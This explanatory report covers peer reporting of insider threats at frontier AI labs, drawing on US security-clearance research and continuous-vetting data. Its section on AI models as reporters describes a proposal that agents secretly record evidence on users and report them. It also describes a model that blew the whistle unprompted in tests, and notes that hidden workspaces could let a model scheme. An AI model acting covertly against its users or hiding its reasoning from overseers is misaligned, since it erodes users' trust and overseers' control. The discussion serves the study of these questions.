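# Peer Reporting of Concerning Colleague Behavior Inside Frontier AI Labs

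## What peer reporting is and what it is meant to catch in a frontier lab

Peer reporting means telling someone with authority about the conduct of a colleague of similar rank. In a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), staff might report to a manager, the security team or a company lawyer. They might report theft, spying, tampering with a model or quietly getting around a safety rule. Governments have long asked people with security clearances to report on one another. AI labs began dealing with this problem recently, and outsiders know little about how often lab staff report a colleague or what happens afterwards.

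In a hypothetical case, an engineer notices that a teammate has switched off logging on a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Logging automatically records who did what to the run and how the run behaved. The teammate says the logs were filling up the disk, but the team moved its logs to separate storage a month ago, and both of them knew about the move. The teammate may have forgotten, or may have changed the wrong setting and felt embarrassed. But someone who wanted to hide a change would also switch off logging first. The engineer has to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom.

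### Insiders and insider threats

The teammate is an insider, a person whom an organization has trusted with access. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines insiders broadly as anyone who has or once had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's people, buildings, equipment, networks or information. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left the organization.

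An insider threat is the danger that such a person uses that access to do harm, whether by theft, espionage, sabotage or disclosure. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) combined the official US definitions and reduced them to two elements: authorized access, and an action that can damage national security, intentionally or not. For a lab, "national security" can be read as "the lab or the public". Because the definition doesn't depend on intent, the engineer, who cannot know why the teammate turned off the logging, can report what happened and leave the motive to whoever investigates.

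Until May 2023, NPSA, the UK government's authority on personnel security, used "insider" only for people who exploited their access or intended to. It now applies the word to everyone with access, partly because its research showed that people also cause harm unintentionally. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin, a former head of NPSA's predecessor, accepts the reasoning but worries that careless use of the new definition in a company announcement could suggest to staff that nobody deserves trust. His concern seems right. The broad definition is useful for deciding who should have access to what, but poorly suited to general staff communications.

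*Undermining safety*, a kind of insider harm that matters especially in an AI lab, means deliberately defeating the lab's safety or security measures, for example by falsifying a test, tampering with a model or evading a control. It does not include arguing against a control, however loudly.

### Reporting a colleague, reporting the company, and disagreeing

Suppose the engineer goes to the security team and describes what the teammate did. That is peer reporting.

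Now change the facts. A director ordered the logging off in order to keep a bad test result from a regulator, and the engineer tells the regulator. That is whistleblowing, the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organization to someone able to act on it. (Strictly, the word could cover the report about the teammate too, and a whistleblower may go to someone inside the company. But people mostly use it where the wrongdoer is the organization or its leaders.)

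In another version of the case, nobody has broken a rule, and the engineer argues in a meeting that the lab logs far too little and should delay its next launch. This is dissent: the engineer accuses no one of misconduct, so an investigator would have nothing to investigate.

The lab's incentives differ greatly between these situations. If the teammate is copying files for a foreign government, the lab is the victim, and its managers have strong reason to want the report early. If the director is hiding a test result, the report may lead to a fine or delay a launch, and it may go to the same people it accuses. Companies have tried to prevent criticism from their own people. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes exit agreements that barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company for life, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It cites an online post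 that put the number of people bound at more than 500. This is why the law concentrates on reports about the company. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes California and EU rules for lab staff, and these include protections for whistleblowers. Dissent is an intermediate case, since a sensible lab wants to hear objections before they become accidents, but a manager with a deadline may not.

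The contrast is less clear in practice. A report about a colleague can also be unwelcome if the colleague is a star researcher, or if an investigation would delay a training run or expose a manager's own lax controls. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI staff raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working. Those warnings were about the company's practices rather than any one person, but staff whose managers dismiss warnings about weak security have little reason to report a colleague who exploits it.

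A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how easily people confuse these acts. The company fired three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. The researchers deny mishandling anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and that OpenAI then defended the firings as a response to a "breach of trust". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, quotes the researchers' open letter, which warned that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", and includes OpenAI's reply that the firings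 were not about raising safety concerns.

The company describes an insider who leaked, and the researchers describe a penalty that frightens people out of safety work. A third observer might see an attempt at whistleblowing. The public facts don't show which description is right. A colleague who sees someone send test results to an outside group has to make the same judgment with less information. The most useful question is probably whether the person got around a safeguard, which is a much better guide than whether they have been complaining about company policy.

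### What an insider could harm

The obvious target for theft is the model weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's protections. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a set of weights may be worth billions of dollars, and insiders are among the most significant theft risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent thief would not disclose the theft and a lab might not either.

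Incidents involving training data and code are better documented. A US jury found a former Google engineer guilty of stealing AI trade secrets from the company. The files ran to thousands of pages and covered hardware designs and software for advanced training. Insiders can also sabotage work without stealing anything. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, mentions an intern at a company in China who allegedly damaged model training by altering code. Few details of that incident are available, but the intern's rank matters because even a junior insider starts with a valid password and some idea of where things are, while an outside attacker has to break in.

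How much one password gives access to depends on the lab. AsiaOne's sources said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search that much material. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

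Someone with access to a model's training could also make the model secretly serve an outside party, a danger that *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines at length.

Safety tests are easier to compromise. A lab relies partly on test results to decide whether to release a model, so an employee who falsifies a result can put a dangerous model into use without touching the model itself. Staff may also have access to unreleased models, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that employees or contractors with privileged access may misuse them, sabotage them or copy them out of the lab. Finally, employees can misuse their badges and their access to on-site meeting rooms and private conversations. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

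Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt tampering, though less likely than foreign states. The two categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and may influence any review of their own conduct. They also worry about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly on training and attract less attention. Peer reporting is far better suited to junior staff, because teammates see their work every day. A chief executive has hardly any peers, and an employee who reports one is a whistleblower, with the incentive problems that whistleblowing brings.

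### Where peer reporting fits among the other protections

Personnel security is the name for the measures by which an organization protects itself against its own trusted people. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies lessons from human insiders to AI systems, sort these measures into three groups:

- *Pre-trust* measures come before the organization gives someone access. They include checks on identity, criminal record, education and work history, and possibly a look for serious debts.
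- *In-trust* measures apply to people who already have access. Software that flags unusual behavior on a network belongs here, and so does peer reporting, in the form of confidential channels through which colleagues and managers can raise concerns.
- *Foundations* are the management and culture that support everything else.

Peer reporting matters because most known insiders turned to harmful activity after they joined, as Martin and Mercer note. People who join with hostile plans are less common. Checks at hiring cannot detect a later change, and *AI Security Priorities* adds that conventional background checks may fail even against people who join with hostile plans, if a capable state has prepared them. Periodic reviews leave long gaps. The British government's standard Security Clearance needs a formal review only every ten years, as Martin points out in his RUSI commentary. Many governments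 would like to fill the gap with continuous evaluation (the US government now mostly says "continuous vetting"), which means ongoing checks on people who already hold access, through automated record searches and reports. Peer reports are thus one input among several, and they depend more than record searches do on staff trusting the security department.

The case for peer reporting is that colleagues see context that logs don't record. In the invented example, the log would show just a gap, and only a teammate knows that the excuse for it is false. Martin calls colleagues and managers "often the best (or only) detectors of insider risk" because software is good at catching plain breaches, such as someone copying out sensitive data, but can't detect what people do offline. Steve Casapulla, a US official at CISA quoted by HSToday, similarly describes people as the "first and best line of defense".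 Both are giving opinions based on experience, and neither provides a count of cases. The argument is still plausible, at least where colleagues see each other in person. Remote work presumably weakens it, and CISA expanded its coverage of hybrid and remote work when it revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

One objection to peer reporting is that many reports will be wrong. Much of what colleagues notice is gray-area behavior, such as debt, drinking or odd hours, which might signal a problem but breaks no clear rule. Martin complains that some official-looking lists of warning signs rest on little more than guesswork. The base rate, meaning how common something is in the whole group before considering evidence about any one person, is presumably tiny for spies in a lab, so even careful observers will mostly report innocent people. Some reports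 will come from grudges, and these can look just like good-faith reports, which the person reporting reasonably believes could be true, even if they prove mistaken. Fear is another problem. People who might report fear retaliation, which is harm done to someone for reporting and ranges from dismissal to exclusion by colleagues. Everyone else may fear being reported and grow careful about what they say. That would be a serious side effect in a lab, because arguing about safety is part of how staff keep the lab safe.

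### What evidence there is

Little published data from AI labs bears on which of these effects is larger. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Research outside AI is also weak. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on the nature and origins of insider risk "flimsy" and add that organizations tend to underestimate the problem because skilled insiders hide. Anyone studying how peer reporting would work in a lab therefore has to draw on three other bodies of evidence.

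US security clearance programs are the closest thing to a large-scale trial of peer reporting, since they require a great many people to report. The labs may also adopt these programs' methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spying (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But unlike most lab researchers, clearance holders have accepted intrusive rules as a condition of the job.

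Espionage cases offer detail that no survey can, because investigators later asked colleagues what they had seen. But the cases include only spies who were caught, and an odd remark seems far more telling once people know that the colleague who made it was a spy.

Research on workplace silence examines why employees keep quiet about problems they have noticed. Because it covers ordinary organizations and ordinary misconduct, it helps explain the engineer's hesitation over the missing logs but is little help in estimating how often the teammate is actually stealing.

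## Which behavior colleagues can see and which they should report

The engineer who noticed the missing logs still doesn't know whether they are something to report. People with US security clearances have had the same difficulty for decades, even though their rules require them to report one another. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) studied why so few of them do. Their study, *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, was written for the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which did research for the US Defense Department. A lab can learn from it because many of the people they spoke to said they would report something serious, but didn't accept that the rules covered the right behavior.

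### The 2003 PERSEREC study

The Defense Department had required supervisors to report since at least 1979, and coworkers since 1987. The coworkers' rule was one short paragraph covering "information with potentially serious security significance". In practice this meant anything in the thirteen categories officials use to decide who may hold a clearance. These include security violations and misuse of computer systems, but also drinking, debt, sexual behavior, emotional disorders and outside activities.

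Wood and Marshall-Mies reviewed the policies, government commission reports and earlier PERSEREC research, and drew on two literature reviews by Robert Giacalone and Theodore Sarbin. They interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies, half of them in the Defense Department. They also held six focus groups at two military installations and an intelligence agency, with 20 supervisors and 19 non-supervisory employees.

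The managers agreed that self-reports were the most common, followed by reports from supervisors. People often reported themselves just before a periodic reinvestigation, when they could expect questions anyway. Coworkers reported very rarely, and then mostly about open behavior that might affect them or others directly, such as violence or a safety breach. This ranking rests on the managers' impressions because none of the agencies kept data on how their reporting channels performed, though earlier studies of case files suggested the same order. If the order holds in a lab, the easiest way to learn that someone switched off a log is for that person to feel safe reporting it.

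Focus group participants sounded sure that they would report clear breaches. If the matter was really important, one supervisor said, "there is no one in this room who wouldn't report to Security". They were much less willing to report a colleague's marital, drinking or mental health problems. One supervisor guessed that 100 such cases went unreported for every one reported. An employee described a man who reeked of alcohol in the elevator. His managers had disciplined him and everyone knew, but he kept drinking. Participants saw this as a personal problem with no clear connection to protecting secrets, and they feared wrecking a career over something that might pass.

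Participants also found the rules too broad to use. Supervisors wanted to know which reports were mandatory and where they had discretion, and an employee pointed out that not everyone has the thirteen categories on their desk. Training didn't help much, since it covered the general duty to report but rarely explained which behaviors counted or why. Even so, participants thought the duty itself was reasonable and wanted to keep it.

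Giacalone and Sarbin disagreed about how far clearer rules could increase reporting. Giacalone expected reporting to stay low, but thought training could raise it slightly if it explained what to report and how each behavior bears on security. Sarbin doubted that any rule could overcome what people learn in childhood about snitching. He also disputed the premise behind the broad rules that drinking or debt reveals a flawed character and that a flawed character leads to spying. He argued that research since the 1920s had repeatedly contradicted this by showing that someone who behaves badly in one situation may behave well in another. If he is right, better training on how drinking relates to espionage can't do much, because the two are unrelated for nearly all drinkers.

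Wood and Marshall-Mies in effect accepted Sarbin's view of personal troubles and Giacalone's view of serious breaches. They recommended a short list, with examples, of behaviors that people must report, and left personal troubles off it. Supervisors would refer people with such troubles to counseling or other help.

The evidence for this split is suggestive. In a 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees, 281 had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, and 35% of those reported it. Of the 23 who had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, 78% reported it. That fits the idea that people report what they recognize as serious, but it is only about 18 people. The focus groups are even weaker evidence, because security staff at each site invited the participants, who described what they would do rather than what they had done. Even a plain breach can look innocent at the time.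 Colleagues of the Navy spy Jerry Whitworth knew that he took classified material home and assumed he was catching up on work.

### The short list, and the broad rules that survived it

PERSEREC acted on the recommendation. *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers* (Wood, Crawford and Lang, 2005) compared what government policies required. According to PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, the center drew up a short list of behaviors that could threaten national security, had counterintelligence agencies review and edit it, and turned it into a brochure called *Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials*, or CORE. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* recommends the brochure to companies and universities, and explains that when reporting calls for judgment, people often hesitate and then report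 nothing. The behaviors in CORE are supposed to need "little or no speculation".

One CORE item is removing classified material from the work area without authorization, by carrying it home, emailing it or faxing it. DCSA, the US agency that oversees defense contractors' security, lists similar acts in *Reporting the Threat*, a sheet for those contractors. They include password cracking, the use of account credentials by unauthorized people, tampering with information systems and sending data to unauthorized domains. A lab could adopt all of these almost word for word.

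Such lists grow easily. The same sheet also includes unexplained expensive purchases and volunteering for duties beyond one's normal scope to gain more access to classified information. In a lab, many of the best researchers volunteer for work outside their job description, so a colleague would have to guess the motive.

Another approach is to list many behaviors and vary how strictly staff must report each one. *U.S. DoD Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* reproduces the tables of a Defense Department directive that does this. Staff can be punished for failing to report most of the listed items, but not solely for failing to report a colleague's unexplained wealth or odd foreign trips. This exception is sensible because colleagues know little about each other's money. But staff can be punished for failing to report "unwarranted work outside of normal duty hours", a rule that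 a lab could not use if its people check training runs at midnight.

CORE never replaced the broad rules. A brochure in the Defense Security Service's *Insider Threats* series told readers it was better to report "overzealously" than never to report. In 2017 a directive from the Security Executive Agent, the official who sets US clearance policy, required clearance holders to report one another's alcohol abuse, excessive debt and apparent mental health problems that might affect the protection of secrets. In ClearanceJobs' *What Coworker Behavior You're Required to Report* (2019), the clearance lawyer Sean Bigley called these categories "obviously quite broad" and asked where compliance ends and paranoid over-reporting begins. He could only advise people to know the rules and use good judgment. Experts PERSEREC interviewed for a 2019 study were still asking for clearer policy. PERSEREC closed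 in October 2024, according to OPA's *Personnel Security*.

The focus groups suggest that people who are told to report everything still decide for themselves what matters, and they lose respect for the rule. This weakens the argument for the overzealous approach, which is that one missed spy can do enormous damage, while a mistaken report may take an investigator an afternoon to resolve. A short list can also hardly work while a longer one remains in force. Labs have more freedom here than government agencies, because a lab writing its own policy can limit the duty to report colleagues to the short list. Employees who also hold government clearances would still have to follow the government's rules.

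### Whether a colleague can tell that an act was unauthorized

Even in the CORE example, a colleague can see a coworker leave with a folder but may not know whether the coworker has permission to take it. An article in HSToday on the slogan "See Something, Say Something" raises this objection. People who share an office often have different levels of access, duties and schedules. To know that a coworker is emailing the wrong person, an employee would have to stand close enough to read the screen, and someone who watches a colleague that closely may be a bigger concern than the colleague.

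The article also criticizes an official training example in which a coworker shows off an expensive watch and becomes uncomfortable when someone asks how he can afford it. To report him accurately, a colleague would need to know what the watch cost and whether it was a gift, and he didn't owe anyone an explanation. The slogan works better for a smoking car abandoned at a busy intersection, which is hard to explain innocently.

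This objection seems decisive in the watch example, because no record would show the security office whether the man was embarrassed or guilty. It seems much weaker in the folder example. The office can look up whether someone had permission to remove a document, so the person reporting doesn't have to know. They can describe what they saw and say that there may have been permission. *Clearance Holders' Reporting Responsibilities*, guidance published by Military.com, similarly tells readers not to conduct their own investigations.

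Labs have an advantage in judging suspicious behavior because software changes usually leave a record of who made and approved them. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay proposing that AI models report misconduct, gives the example of someone who modifies a safety test to skip three cases, with a note saying that the cases were unreliable. This looks like sabotage, but the record shows that two senior engineers approved the change, an earlier ticket documented the problem, and better tests replaced the old ones. A teammate with ordinary access to the record could check this in a few minutes without searching anyone's private files. Approval makes an innocent explanation more likely but doesn't prove it, since the approvers may have been careless or involved themselves.

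### An illustrative table for a lab

One supervisor in the PERSEREC focus groups suggested sorting behavior like traffic lights, with red for really serious acts and yellow for caution. The table below illustrates how a frontier lab could apply that idea. It does not reproduce any lab's policy.

| What a colleague notices | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the result of a safety test | Report at once | The lab may release a dangerous model because of it. If the change was a real correction, the records can show that quickly. |
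| Someone copies model weights to a personal device or an outside account | Report at once | Hardly any job requires it, and the lab cannot reliably get a copy back. |
| Someone uses another person's credentials | Report at once | It breaks a clear rule whatever the motive, and the logs will show the wrong name. |
| Someone requests access that their work doesn't seem to explain | Ask them, or raise it with a manager | They may have a new project, and a manager can check. |
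| Someone skips a required review | Ask them, or raise it with a manager | Haste is a common cause. If they hide it or keep doing it, report it. |
| Someone criticizes the lab or its safety policy | Do not report | Criticism gets around no safeguard, and the lab needs to hear it. |
| Someone joins an open letter | Do not report | A signature expresses an opinion. Handing over confidential files would be a separate act. |
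| A colleague's nationality | Do not report | It is not conduct, and treating it as a warning sign puts innocent people under suspicion. |
| A colleague's private life, such as debt, drinking or relationships | Do not report | Coworkers can rarely judge whether it affects security. A worried friend can offer help or suggest counseling. |

The engineer's case starts in the middle of the table. Asking the teammate would normally settle it, but the teammate has already given an explanation that doesn't hold up. The engineer should now go to a manager or the security team instead of asking the teammate again, since a guilty person would use the warning to remove evidence.

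The row on private life is the most debatable, because US clearance rules take the opposite approach. Leaving private life out could mean missing a serious problem, since a colleague's money troubles may occasionally be the only visible sign of something worse. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy whom Wood and Marshall-Mies quote, said from prison that he wished someone had told a supervisor he was struggling, and that this would have stopped him at least for a while. His account is plausible, although a spy explaining his own crime is not the most reliable witness. One supervisor in the focus groups had forced herself to voice a worry about a woman's fitness to hold a clearance. Officials dismissed it, and the woman soon had a complete breakdown.

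In both cases, though, the person first needed help, and a report to security is a poor way to get it. One supervisor in the study joked that going to Security meant "the death penalty", and many supervisors preferred to handle problems through human resources. A lab can keep a route to counseling that doesn't go through the security team. It would lose few reports, because people rarely make reports of this kind even when the rules require them. Threats of violence are an exception, and the focus groups accepted the idea of reporting those.

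### What colleagues can no longer see

A list of reportable acts is useful only if someone can notice them. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and changing files. An engineer who once asked one teammate to help with a training script and another to review it may now use a separate agent for each task, so teammates see only the finished change, or nothing at all.

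Dishonest engineers used to need either the skill to do everything alone or a plausible story for the colleagues who helped. With agents, they may need neither. Agents also make it harder to know who is responsible. In the invented case, the teammate might say that an agent switched off the logging while fixing something else. The engineer would then have to wonder whether the teammate asked for it, as well as whether anyone allowed it. The agent's record of instructions and commands could show this, probably more reliably than anyone's memory. But coworkers have little reason to read each other's instructions to an agent, so the evidence ends up with whoever monitors the logs.

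Some of the acts in the table are easier for colleagues to notice than others. Copying weights happens on a server, so a colleague would probably learn of it only by luck, from a shared screen or a careless remark. People who know what a test result should have been can see that it was changed, but there may be fewer of them as agents run more of the tests. Borrowed credentials are easier to notice, at least when one person asks another for a password. Colleagues can still hear a false excuse or a request to leave a failure out of a report.

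We can only infer how much less lab colleagues now see of each other's behavior. People who type less code may spend more time discussing it, and colleagues can notice concerning behavior in those discussions too. Visibility was also uneven before agents. Some employees in the PERSEREC focus groups saw their supervisor only once a year. Sarbin, writing about computer networks in 2001, suggested that impersonal workplaces may weaken loyalty between colleagues and so make people more willing to report, although he thought ordinary civility would still hold them back. Lab staff who work mainly with agents might therefore be more willing to report a colleague but notice less behavior to report.

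The change also weakens a common argument for protecting staff who speak up. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign text, argues that employees are often the first, and potentially the only, people able to spot misconduct or safety shortcuts at an AI company. That may become less true as agents take over the detailed work.

### AI models as reporters of misconduct

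Since agents now see much of what teammates used to see, *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that agents report evidence of misconduct they come across, through a channel the lab provides. The reports would come from models already doing other work, such as writing code or monitoring AI use, rather than from a dedicated surveillance system.

In the essay's main example, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a training pipeline. The agent opens a permissions file and finds that an outside account can reach unreleased versions of a model. It traces the change to the engineer who gave it the task, who has also disabled the alerts for unauthorized access and added an unexplained route for sending data out of the company. The agent reports this without telling the engineer. Any colleague who saw this evidence should report it too, but in a team that relies on agents, perhaps no colleague would see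 it.

The essay includes draft instructions for less obvious cases. Before reporting, a model should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether a human employee might know something it doesn't, whether it can look further without alerting the suspect, and how much time this would take from its task. In the example of the three skipped test cases, the model should not file a report.

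Another of its examples is harder. Over three earlier sessions, a user asked the model to omit a known test failure from an incident report, soften a public document's language about dangerous behavior, and prepare talking points for an outside audit that contradict the lab's own data. The model is supposed to finish its current task if that task is legitimate, act normally, and record the evidence where the user can't read it. The pattern looks bad, but the user may be following a director's orders. In that case the model has found wrongdoing by the company, and the company has much less reason to welcome the discovery.

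One objection is that the idea may not add anything, because labs can already run software that monitors what staff and agents do, and it may catch the same acts. The essay acknowledges this but argues that a separate source of reports would still be worth having, because someone could compromise the monitor or belong to the team that runs it. It also says labs will probably be reluctant, because a model that can report a colleague can also report the company, and suggests that regulation may be necessary.

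False alarms are probably the most serious practical problem. Models handle far more material than any employee, so even a low error rate could produce more reports than reviewers can read. An insider could also plant evidence to mislead the reviewers, or use the channel to damage a rival. Staff who know that their tools may report them could become more guarded with each other. According to the essay, the added loss of privacy is small, since labs already plan extensive monitoring and a model would use only the access it has. That underrates how users would feel about a work assistant quietly keeping notes on them.

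Those hidden notes also create a danger. To investigate a user without alerting them, a model would need a workspace, and perhaps reasoning, that the user can't see. A model with bad aims could use the same space to scheme. The essay proposes keeping both open to reviewers and other monitoring systems. This helps only if those reviewers and systems are trustworthy, and some reviewers may be insiders.

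Models already do something like this. The essay quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that occasionally blew the whistle in test scenarios where an organization was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic called the behavior unintended and advised against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. The essay argues that nobody has yet trained models to do this well, but that progress seems possible. It calls for tests of whether models can tell when a report is appropriate, and notes that even defining the right answer may be difficult.

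Until such tests exist, a lab would do better to start with the "report at once" rows of the table and to treat a model's report as a lead for a human to check. Those rows are narrow, and a model can look up approvals faster than a person can. In the engineer's case, an agent could find the gap in the logs and the date when the team moved them to separate storage. But it would not know that the teammate had blamed a full disk unless the teammate had put that excuse in writing.

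## Continuous evaluation programs and how few reports reach them

The US government combines automated checks with a duty to report colleagues. Computers search official records for signs of trouble among nearly four million people in positions of trust. Government researchers found that most known problems did not reach the Defense Department's security files, even though someone in authority usually knew about them already.

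### From scheduled reinvestigations to continuous vetting

Officials used to investigate clearance holders before granting access and then again at long intervals. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones's guide for clearance holders, puts the interval around 2017 at six years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for a Secret one. An employee arrested a year after an investigation could keep full access for years before the security office investigated again, unless the employee or a colleague reported the arrest.

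Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Jones explains that a 1995 executive order still requires periodic reinvestigation, but officials decided that enrolling someone in continuous vetting satisfies the requirement. DCSA, which also conducts most federal background investigations, stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that agencies scheduled 73 reinvestigations between April and June 2026, compared with 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025. Cleared contractor staff still fill in a long questionnaire every five years.

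Enrollment is now the last of six vetting steps listed by RAND, a research organization, after the background investigation and the eligibility decision. By June 2026 agencies had enrolled 78% of the vetted workforce. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, the council says this includes everyone in a national security position. Agencies had enrolled only 54% of people in "public trust" jobs, where misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security. The council expects to finish enrollment in September 2028, two years later than it first planned.

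Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that about 948,000 of the people enrolled work for contractors, roughly a quarter of the total. The figure of nearly four million enrolled people comes from these two numbers.

### What happens after an alert

DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* and a one-page summary from DCSA describe the process, which has five steps:

1. Software searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records. It can do this at any time while the person holds a clearance.
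2. A relevant new record, such as an arrest, produces an alert.
3. DCSA staff assess whether the alert is valid and worth investigating.
4. Investigators gather the facts, including anything that makes the problem less serious.
5. Adjudicators, the officials who decide who may hold a clearance, uphold, suspend or revoke it.

In the last quarter of 2025, the checks produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council. At that rate, a hundred people would produce four or five alerts a year. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems in high-risk positions three years earlier than the old system did, and in moderate-risk positions seven years earlier.

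The volume of alerts has been hard to manage. Czyz (2026) told Congress on behalf of GAO in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones estimated from an official chart that new alerts peaked near 125,000 that summer and then fell to about 50,000 a quarter. The Performance Accountability Council gave no reason for the decline. Even so, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

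Most alerts are probably minor. The Department of Homeland Security told an advisory committee that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and had rated 92% of them low-risk and 2% high-risk. The department must count alerts much more broadly than the council does, so its total is not comparable with the council's.

The council's quarterly reports don't include the number of alerts that led to someone losing a clearance. Contractors were still asking DCSA for better data in September 2026, and one complained that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new jobs.

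Older figures give some idea of the outcomes. *Improving Mental Health Reporting Practices in Between Personnel Security Investigations* (Jaros, Tadle and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 295,674 incident reports in the Defense Department's security files from fiscal years 2010 to 2015. An incident report is a formal entry about a possible problem, made by a security manager, the local official responsible for clearances. The information may come from the person concerned, a coworker, a supervisor or another source. Security managers suspended access at the outset in 25% of cases. Officials closed half of the reports without a formal decision on the clearance. Another 22% ended in the person's favor and 17% against, and nearly all the rest were still open.

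That is far from the "death penalty" that one supervisor in the 2003 PERSEREC study joked about. But the typical closed case took about four months, and an open file can do damage during that time.

### What Directive 3 requires people to report

Automated checks didn't replace the duty to report. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, the 2017 directive on reporting colleagues, still applies to everyone with a clearance or a sensitive position. The PERSEREC study *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) lists the directive's requirements in a table.

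Everyone covered must self-report personal foreign travel and close or continuing contacts with foreigners. People with Secret access must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and any attempt to blackmail or entice them into giving up classified information. People with Top Secret access must report all of this plus foreign bank accounts, foreign property, new marriages, new people in the home, and windfalls of $10,000 or more.

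The list of what to report about others is shorter but much vaguer. It covers alcohol abuse, apparent mental health problems, criminal conduct, illegal drug use, unexplained affluence, misuse of government property or information systems, and unwillingness to follow security rules. The final item is any activity that raises doubts about whether the person should keep their clearance.

Most of the items people report about themselves are dated events, such as a trip, a wedding or an arrest, while many of those they report about colleagues are judgments. The 2003 focus groups had already found similar rules too broad to use. A Defense Department manual makes the problem worse by adding any behavior that seems "abnormal" and suggests impaired judgment, reliability or maturity.

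### The 2019 study of missing reports

Researchers had long known that people under-report, but not by how much, because they could not count events that nobody had recorded. Dickerhoof and colleagues got around this by starting with serious events that another part of the Defense Department had already recorded and checking whether each one also appeared in the security files.

The researchers used five databases, mostly covering 2014 to 2017. These held sexual assault reports, Army criminal investigations, positive drug tests on active-duty service members, alerts from an early version of continuous vetting, and military discharges for alcoholism, drugs or criminal misconduct. The rules required someone to report all of these events. The researchers used Social Security numbers to find each person in the security system, then looked for an incident report that matched the event.

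A report counted as a match if it was in a relevant category and was made within a set period. For a positive drug test, for example, the category could be drug involvement, criminal conduct or personal conduct, and the report had to follow within one, two or six months. For discharges, the researchers looked at the months before, because the misconduct preceded the discharge. The investigations database recorded only the year, so any report in a relevant category from that year or the next counted.

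The table gives the share of events with no matching report. The strict rule accepts only one category and the shortest period, while the loose rule accepts any relevant category and the longest period.

| Event | Number examined | Missing under the strict rule | Missing under the loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 92% | 81% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 73% | 66% |
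| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 98% | 91% |
| Arrest | 687 | 93% | 86% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 96% | 94% |
| Protection order | 182 | 95% | 90% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 99% | 81% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 99% | 65% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 99% | 80% |

These percentages follow from the study's counts. Its summary instead gives 82% for assaults and 86% for both warrants and protection orders, which seem to be mistakes.

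The study's headline range, 65% to 99%, overstates the uncertainty. The 99% figures come from asking whether a security manager filed a report under one category in the last month before a discharge, which is a poor test because a discharge takes time to process. Dickerhoof and colleagues think the lower figures for discharges are closer to the truth. Even those may be too high, since some of the misconduct happened more than six months earlier.

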